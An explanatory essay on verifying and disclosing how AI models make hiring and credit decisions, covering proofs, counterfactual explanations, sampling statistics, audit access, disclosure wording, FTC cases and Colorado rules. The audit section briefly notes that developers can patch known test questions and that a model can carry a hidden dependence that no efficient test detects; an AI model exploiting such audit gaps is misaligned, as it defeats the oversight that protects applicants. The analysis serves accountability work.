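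Similar methods can support claims about training. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a common fine-tuning method takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids proving each step by certifying the result of training. It proves in about a minute that a committed model with just over a billion parameters reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs an auditor chose. That proof doesn't show which data the developer used, so most claims about training data still depend on the developer's records.

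### What would have changed the result

Refused applicants often want to know what would have led to an approval, and *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling them. In its example, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 and states that an income of £45,000 would have led to an offer. The explanation keeps every other input the same, and the lender doesn't have to reveal how the model works.

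The statement is true if the same version of the model approves the changed application, however complex the model is. With a language model, the lender would have to report how often the model approved it over many runs.

There are usually many true statements of this kind. The applicant who scored 60 when 80 was required could have passed with £20,000 more income, with four more years of credit history, or with £10,000 more income and two more years of history. Wachter and colleagues prefer small changes, but whether £20,000 is a smaller change than four years depends on how the lender compares money with time. They suggest giving people several different options, chosen partly for what they can realistically change. That seems right, since a lender could otherwise pick the option that sounds least controversial.

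Some features can't change alone. Nobody can gain four years of credit history without growing four years older, and a model that uses age may then produce a different result. Wachter and colleagues stress that statements about what would have changed a result describe the model, not the world. If a model scores Capricorns higher, a different birthday would have changed the result, even though birthdays have nothing to do with repaying loans.

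The statement also covers only the values the lender tried. In the earlier example of a score that fell before it rose, approval at one income didn't guarantee approval at another. The statement applies to future applications only if the lender agrees to keep using the same model.

### What a clean sample shows

When a model is too large to verify, firms have to rely on samples. Suppose a hiring vendor picks 3,000 CVs at random, changes the name on each, and finds that no decision changes. If the true rate of changed decisions is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. The vendor can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. More generally, after n trials with no changed decisions, the upper limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

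A rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 changed decisions among a million applicants. To lower the limit to one in a million, the vendor would need three million clean pairs. If one of the 3,000 decisions had changed, the limit would have been about 0.16%. Tumlin and colleagues' tool has a similar sampling mode for networks too large for a full proof. For an object detector, 9,230 samples supported a claim that covers 99.9% of inputs with 99.9% confidence.

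The calculation holds only if the vendor draws the CVs at random from the people the claim covers. CVs from one client's office jobs won't support a claim about warehouse jobs. The limit applies to applicants on average, so if only 100 of the 3,000 CVs come from people over 60, the limit for that group is 3%. The vendor must also fix the sample size in advance and report every run. If it adjusts the model after each failure and retests on the same CVs, it will eventually pass, but the result will prove very little.

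An edit may change more than one thing. A different first name can suggest another race, but also another age, class or religion. Editing the skin tone in a photograph can alter its brightness and contrast or leave traces of the editing software. The vendor therefore can't be sure that race was the reason if the decision changes, and if it stays the same, the edit may have been too weak for the model to detect. The vendor can reduce both problems by using many names for each group and by swapping names within a group to see how often decisions change anyway. A field in a table is easier to test because the vendor can change it alone. However, changing "sex" to female while "relationship" still contains "husband" creates an applicant who may not resemble anyone in the training data.

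### What an auditor can see

Anyone who can query a model can test the last few kinds of claim. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the answers show how the system behaves. Google went further when it lobbied the EU in 2021, arguing that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls that claim unsubstantiated.

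Casper and colleagues describe several limits of auditing a system through queries alone. Unusual failures are hard to find because the auditor has to guess which inputs will trigger them, and the auditor can't examine parts of the system separately. For example, a hiring product may contain a filter that removes names before the model sees a CV. Changing the names would then have no effect, even if the model itself would favour some of them, so the audit would not protect an employer that bought the same model without the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

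Access to the weights allows an auditor to search for failures more efficiently, fine-tune the model to bring out hidden behaviour, and examine its activations. Formal verification also requires it. To check process claims, an auditor needs what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which includes the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Developers often object that such access would expose their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis on the developer's systems without being able to copy the weights.

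Querying a model can disprove the claim "the name never matters" if changing only the name changes a single decision. Queries can also put a statistical limit on how often the name matters, but they can't establish that it never does if the model has too many possible inputs to try. Theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model can contain a hidden dependence that no efficient test will detect, even with full access to the model.

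All this evidence can also go out of date. A proof applies to one set of weights, so the developer has to repeat it after retraining. A statistical limit can fail even if the model never changes, because the applicants can change. Suppose a model's decision depends on the name for one in ten people in a group that makes up 0.5% of applicants, and for no one else. The overall rate is 0.05%, which is within the vendor's limit of 0.1%. If the employer starts recruiting in a new city and the group grows to 5% of applicants, the rate rises to 0.5%. The model's fingerprint would still match, so the vendor also has to monitor who is applying.

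## How should a disclosure be worded, and who answers if it is false?

A vendor that has tested its model still has to describe the results in words an applicant can follow. Suppose an employer asks applicants to record video answers to five questions and posts this notice on its careers page: "Our AI evaluates communication skills and problem solving, and does not consider race or gender."

The software comes from an outside vendor. It transcribes the applicant's speech, and a neural network scores the transcript from 0 to 100. The vendor trained the network to predict the marks that interviewers gave earlier applicants for communication and problem solving. The employer rejects anyone who scores below 60.

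### One sentence, phrase by phrase

The phrase "our AI" in a disclosure doesn't identify the vendor or the version. If the vendor retrains the network in March, nobody can tell whether the disclosure describes the old version or the new one. A rejected applicant also won't know which company holds the evidence.

The wording "Evaluates communication skills and problem solving" describes what the vendor intended the network to measure. The network learned to predict interviewers' marks, and if interviewers preferred people who talked for longer, it may have learned to give longer answers higher scores. Many applicants will also assume that the network evaluates only those two skills, but the vendor has no way of knowing whether that is true.

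"Does not consider race or gender" is true in the sense that the network has no field for either. But an applicant may mention maternity leave or speak in a dialect that correlates with race. And if the transcription software makes more errors with certain accents, the network may score those applicants lower because their transcripts are unclear.

Most applicants will understand the sentence to mean that the two skills decide the score and that race and gender make no difference. The employer has no evidence for either claim, but it could defend every phrase by choosing a convenient meaning of "evaluates" or "consider".

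### A notice the employer could defend

A better notice separates what the vendor built, what it measured and what nobody has checked. The figures here are invented too.

| Kind of statement | Wording | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Design | "Software made by Vendor X (version 4.2) turns your answers into text and scores the text from 0 to 100. Vendor X trained it to predict the marks that interviewers gave earlier applicants for communication and problem solving. The scoring model receives only this text, without the video or any form where you gave your race or gender. We reject applicants who score below 60." | the vendor, except for the cut-off |
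| Measured reliance | "Vendor X edited 2,000 earlier interviews. On average, scores fell by 9 points when it removed practical examples, and by 5 when it shortened answers but kept all the content." | the vendor |
| Tested non-reliance | "Vendor X swapped male and female names and other gendered words in 6,000 texts, picked at random from last year's applicants. Two pass-or-fail results changed. For similar applicants, we are 95% confident that this swap would change fewer than 11 results in 10,000." | the vendor, using the employer's records |
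| Known gaps | "Nobody has tested whether accent or dialect affects the score. You can ask for an interview with a person instead." | both |

Because two results changed, the employer can't claim that gendered words never matter. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of changes at 3/n when none are observed. With two changes, the limit is about 6.3/n, or 0.105% for 6,000 texts. The test also began with finished text, so it can't detect errors in transcribing women's voices.

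If the vendor published the result for shortened answers, it would have to explain why the same content earns a lower score in fewer words, and it might prefer to retrain the network. The original sentence would never have prompted anyone to run that test. But admitting the gap on accents doesn't make the tool lawful if accents turn out to lower one ethnic group's scores.

The original notice has 15 words and the new one about 150, so fewer people will read it to the end. The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law required plain language without technical jargon, and "95% confident" is close to jargon. The employer could put the test results behind a link and start the notice with a short version: "Software will score the text of your answers. We don't give it your race or gender, but things connected with them, such as dialect, may affect your score. You can ask for a person instead."

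Applicants lose a simple reassurance, but the employer had no right to give it. They learn instead that practical examples help, and anyone whose speech is often transcribed incorrectly by software has a reason to ask for a human interviewer.

### What happens when a statement is wrong

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who interpret it reasonably and concerns something that matters to their choices. The firm need not have meant to mislead anyone. A firm must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. An employer or vendor that relied on an unusual meaning of "consider" would therefore have a weak defence.

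The commission's closest cases concern what vendors told buyers. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that the software was free of racial and gender bias. IntelliVision had also advertised that it trained the software on millions of faces. According to the commission, it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. The settlement barred such misrepresentations and required IntelliVision to support future claims about accuracy or bias with competent testing.

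In April 2025 the commission brought a similar case against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission cited a test in which the detector was right 53% of the time on general text, and alleged that Workado had trained the model only on academic writing. In both cases the commission only had to compare the advertisement with the evidence the company held, without working out what the model relied on.

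The commission may have become less keen to bring AI cases since then. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against the writing tool Rytr, citing the administration's policy on AI. But that order concerned a tool that could produce fake reviews, not a false description of a model.

A violation of Colorado's new act counts as a deceptive trade practice, according to the General Assembly's summary of the bill. But Staney notes that only the attorney general can enforce the act, and that firms get 60 days to correct violations. An applicant who received a false reason could report it but could not sue under the act.

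Applicants have instead sued vendors under older laws. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, Derek Mobley alleged that Workday's screening software had discriminated by race, age and disability in more than 100 job applications. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. The 2024 ruling could still lead to more disclosure, because a court can order a vendor being sued to produce evidence about its model that an employer may never have seen.

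*Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in a California state court in January 2026, relies on a different theory. Erin Kistler and another applicant alleged that Eightfold compiles information on job seekers and scores their fit for a job from 0 to 5. They argued that these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, like a credit bureau's files. Eightfold responded that it uses data that candidates or its customers provide. If the applicants are right, job seekers have a right to see their files and dispute errors without first proving what the model relied on.

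New York City's experience suggests that a duty to give notice achieves little if the city waits for complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforces Local Law 144. The department responsible had received two complaints in two years. When auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls did not reach the right place. The department found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies it reviewed, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

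Applicants can see when a notice is missing, but they will struggle to recognize and complain about false criteria, because one rejection doesn't show that a network gives long answers higher scores. A regulator that wants to catch false statements therefore has to request the test results itself.

### The employer must speak, but the vendor knows

The employer publishes the interview notice, but the vendor holds most of the evidence for it. According to a summary on Mondaq, Colorado's act divides liability for discrimination between the developer (here, the vendor) and the deployer (the employer) based on their relative fault. A developer is generally liable only for uses it intended or marketed. The act voids contract clauses that shift one party's liability to the other.

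Those provisions cover discrimination. If a reason is inaccurate but harms nobody's protected rights, the employer still has to rely on its contract with the vendor. The August draft would have given employers some bargaining power, because they could not have complied without an explanation from the vendor. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a guide by the law firm Fisher Phillips, concluded that employers could not use a tool in Colorado if its vendor couldn't supply the principal reasons for individual outputs. A large employer can make supplying those reasons a condition of purchase, but a shop that hires five people a year probably has to accept the vendor's standard terms.

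The American Financial Services Association, a lenders' group, proposed another arrangement in its comment *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026). One deployer would be accountable for each decision, and vendors would have a limited duty to help it. This would spare applicants conflicting notices about the same decision. But vendors would have to help only with requests to see or correct personal data, not with finding the reasons for a decision, where the deployer most needs help.

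Colorado's attorney general also asked whether developers should have to disclose the tests they ran, and say so if they ran none. AFSA objected that complete results could expose proprietary methods, and asked that developers be allowed to summarise. That seems fair for detailed results, but admitting that it never tested accents would reveal nothing about how a vendor's network works. Requiring developers to disclose that they ran no tests would also remove the advantage that the act gives to those who don't investigate.

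### Should a firm that can't explain a model be allowed to use it?

Under both Colorado's August draft and the US consumer bureau's 2022 circular, not understanding its model doesn't excuse a firm. The argument is that the firm chose the model and the applicant didn't, so the firm should be held responsible if it doesn't understand it. If ignorance were an excuse, a firm would be safer never looking for the reasons behind its model's decisions.

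The US Chamber of Commerce opposed the Colorado clause. In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) called it an "explainability mandate" that in practice prohibits any system that "cannot be reverse-engineered to produce individualized explanations". Crenshaw warned that broad duties could deter firms from using tools that reduce human bias, and might lead small businesses to abandon them. Crenshaw also argued that the clause went beyond the act, which requires a plain description of the decision first and further details only on request. This last objection has some merit, since the act's list doesn't mention reasons. But it concerns the attorney general's powers, and the legislature could resolve it by amending the act.

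The demand's feasibility depends on what counts as an accurate explanation. The firm could not use any large network if it had to trace every internal step, but it could use many if it had to confirm its stated reasons by experiment. Suppose an applicant scores 54 in the video interview, and adding one practical example to the text raises the score to 63. The vendor could then show, with one more run of the network, that the lack of examples was a reason for the rejection.

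A more important reason that a vendor can't rule out a feature is that nobody tested for it. The August clause did not specify how a deployer should establish its reasons, so a cautious firm might have read it as demanding certainty. A rule could instead require the firm to test a published list of features on the same version of the model and keep the results. That would still exclude a tool whose vendor refuses to run such tests, which seems right when the tool decides who gets a job or a loan.

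Cost is a more serious objection for firms that make few decisions. One unnamed AFSA member estimated that compliance for one type of employment decision, which it makes 10 to 15 times a year, would take four to six months and cost over $200,000. That is at least $13,000 per decision in the first year, though the estimate covers all the proposed duties, not just giving reasons. Most of the cost seems to be fixed, so an employer with 10,000 applicants would spend about $20 on each. A firm that makes 15 such decisions a year might reasonably have a person make them instead.

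### Trade secrets and gaming

AFSA also argued that detailed disclosures would expose lenders' models to competitors and help fraudsters get around them. This concern applies more to disclosing numbers than to disclosing reasons. If a secret scorecard multiplies 12 features by weights and adds a starting value, it has 13 unknown numbers, and 13 people who know their exact scores and all their inputs could usually work out all 13 together. A notice that names two or three reasons without figures reveals far less.

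The August draft allowed a deployer to withhold trade secrets from its disclosure if it told the applicant it had done so. AFSA pointed out that the separate rules on requests for personal data covered scores and all inputs but gave deployers no such protection. Extending the protection to those scores would be reasonable, but it would not help a firm that doesn't know its reasons, because it has no secret to withhold.

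Gaming is a problem when people can change a feature without changing what it is supposed to measure. An applicant who learns that long answers score well can pad them, making the score a worse measure of communication, but one who learns that verified income matters has to earn more to benefit. If disclosure would make a hiring criterion useless, that often suggests the criterion was a shortcut. An exception makes sense for fraud detection, because even a good indicator stops working once criminals know to avoid it.

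In credit, the two sides disagree less than these objections suggest. AFSA accepts the federal standard that lenders give accurate, specific principal reasons for refusing an applicant, and treats it as applying to complex algorithms. But it also asked Colorado to approve a form notice telling applicants only that software had scored and assessed their application. That notice would be true for everyone the lender refused, so no one could use it to find a mistake.

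### Reasons that people can challenge

Privacy groups and researchers on contestability, the ability to dispute a decision, start by asking what a refused person can do with a reason. In the comment published by Contestability, Thornhill describes an applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information", which gives the applicant nothing to investigate. If the notice instead gave the reason as four recorded months of relevant experience against a required twelve, the applicant could dispute the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or the inference the employer drew.

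The comment also separates the factors behind a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. In the interview example, a lack of practical examples may explain the score of 54, and the vendor can answer for that score. An applicant might accept it and still question why 54 meant rejection. The employer chose the cut-off of 60, so only the employer can answer for it.

A useful notice for this applicant might read: "You scored 54, and we required 60. Our software recorded 38 words for your third answer." Someone who spoke for two minutes would see that the transcription had failed. Zweifel-Keegan explains that Colorado's right of correction covers inaccurate personal data but not opinions, predictions or scores. The applicant could therefore argue for correcting the transcript, but not for changing the score directly. If the applicant asked for human review, the employer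 would have 45 days to complete it under the adopted rules. Staney reports that AI may not assist the reviewer.

AFSA worries that such reviews replace a tested, consistent model with human discretion, which can also be discriminatory. This risk is a good reason to record what reviewers looked at and why they changed a result, as Thornhill proposes. It is a weaker argument against review when the applicant can point to a likely error, such as a 38-word transcript of a two-minute answer.

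A reason that people can challenge may still be false. The employer could cite four months of experience when the network had lowered the applicant's score for dialect. The applicant would spend weeks correcting an employment record that had not affected the score. Firms therefore need to test a reason for accuracy before they make it easy to dispute.

EPIC, a US privacy research centre, also wants firms to assess risks before deployment. In July 2026, it and two consumer groups asked Colorado to require these assessments and to clarify the limits of the right to correct violations. At the October hearing, EPIC's counsel Kara Williams objected that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. A risk assessment could have revealed the problem with long answers before the employer rejected anyone, whereas a refusal notice can only disclose it afterwards.

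### Could audits of outcomes replace reasons?

Some people would stop requiring reasons for decisions and check results instead. AFSA doesn't go that far, but its case for automated lending rests partly on lenders' ability to test a model for unequal effects and apply it consistently. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual bias audit that divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women pass the video interview, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. US employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

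An auditor can calculate this without knowing how the network works, so the method suits models that nobody can explain. It also detects harm that accurate reasons would not reveal. Every rejected woman might receive a true notice that she gave too few practical examples, and none could tell from her notice that the criterion excluded women more often than men.

But suppose poor microphones make the transcription fail for 5% of men and 5% of women, and those applicants are all rejected. The audit would miss the fault because the ratio between the groups would not change. Each of those applicants would lose a chance at a job because of an error that a specific reason would have revealed. A lender's audit would likewise miss an applicant who typed an income of 40,000 instead of 60,000.

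An audit and a reason therefore can't substitute for each other, and the employer in the interview example should provide both. If a firm can't yet test its reasons, an audit could justify limited uses, such as setting the order in which a recruiter reads all the applications. It would not justify automatic rejection, because the people rejected couldn't find out whether the software had even transcribed their answers correctly.
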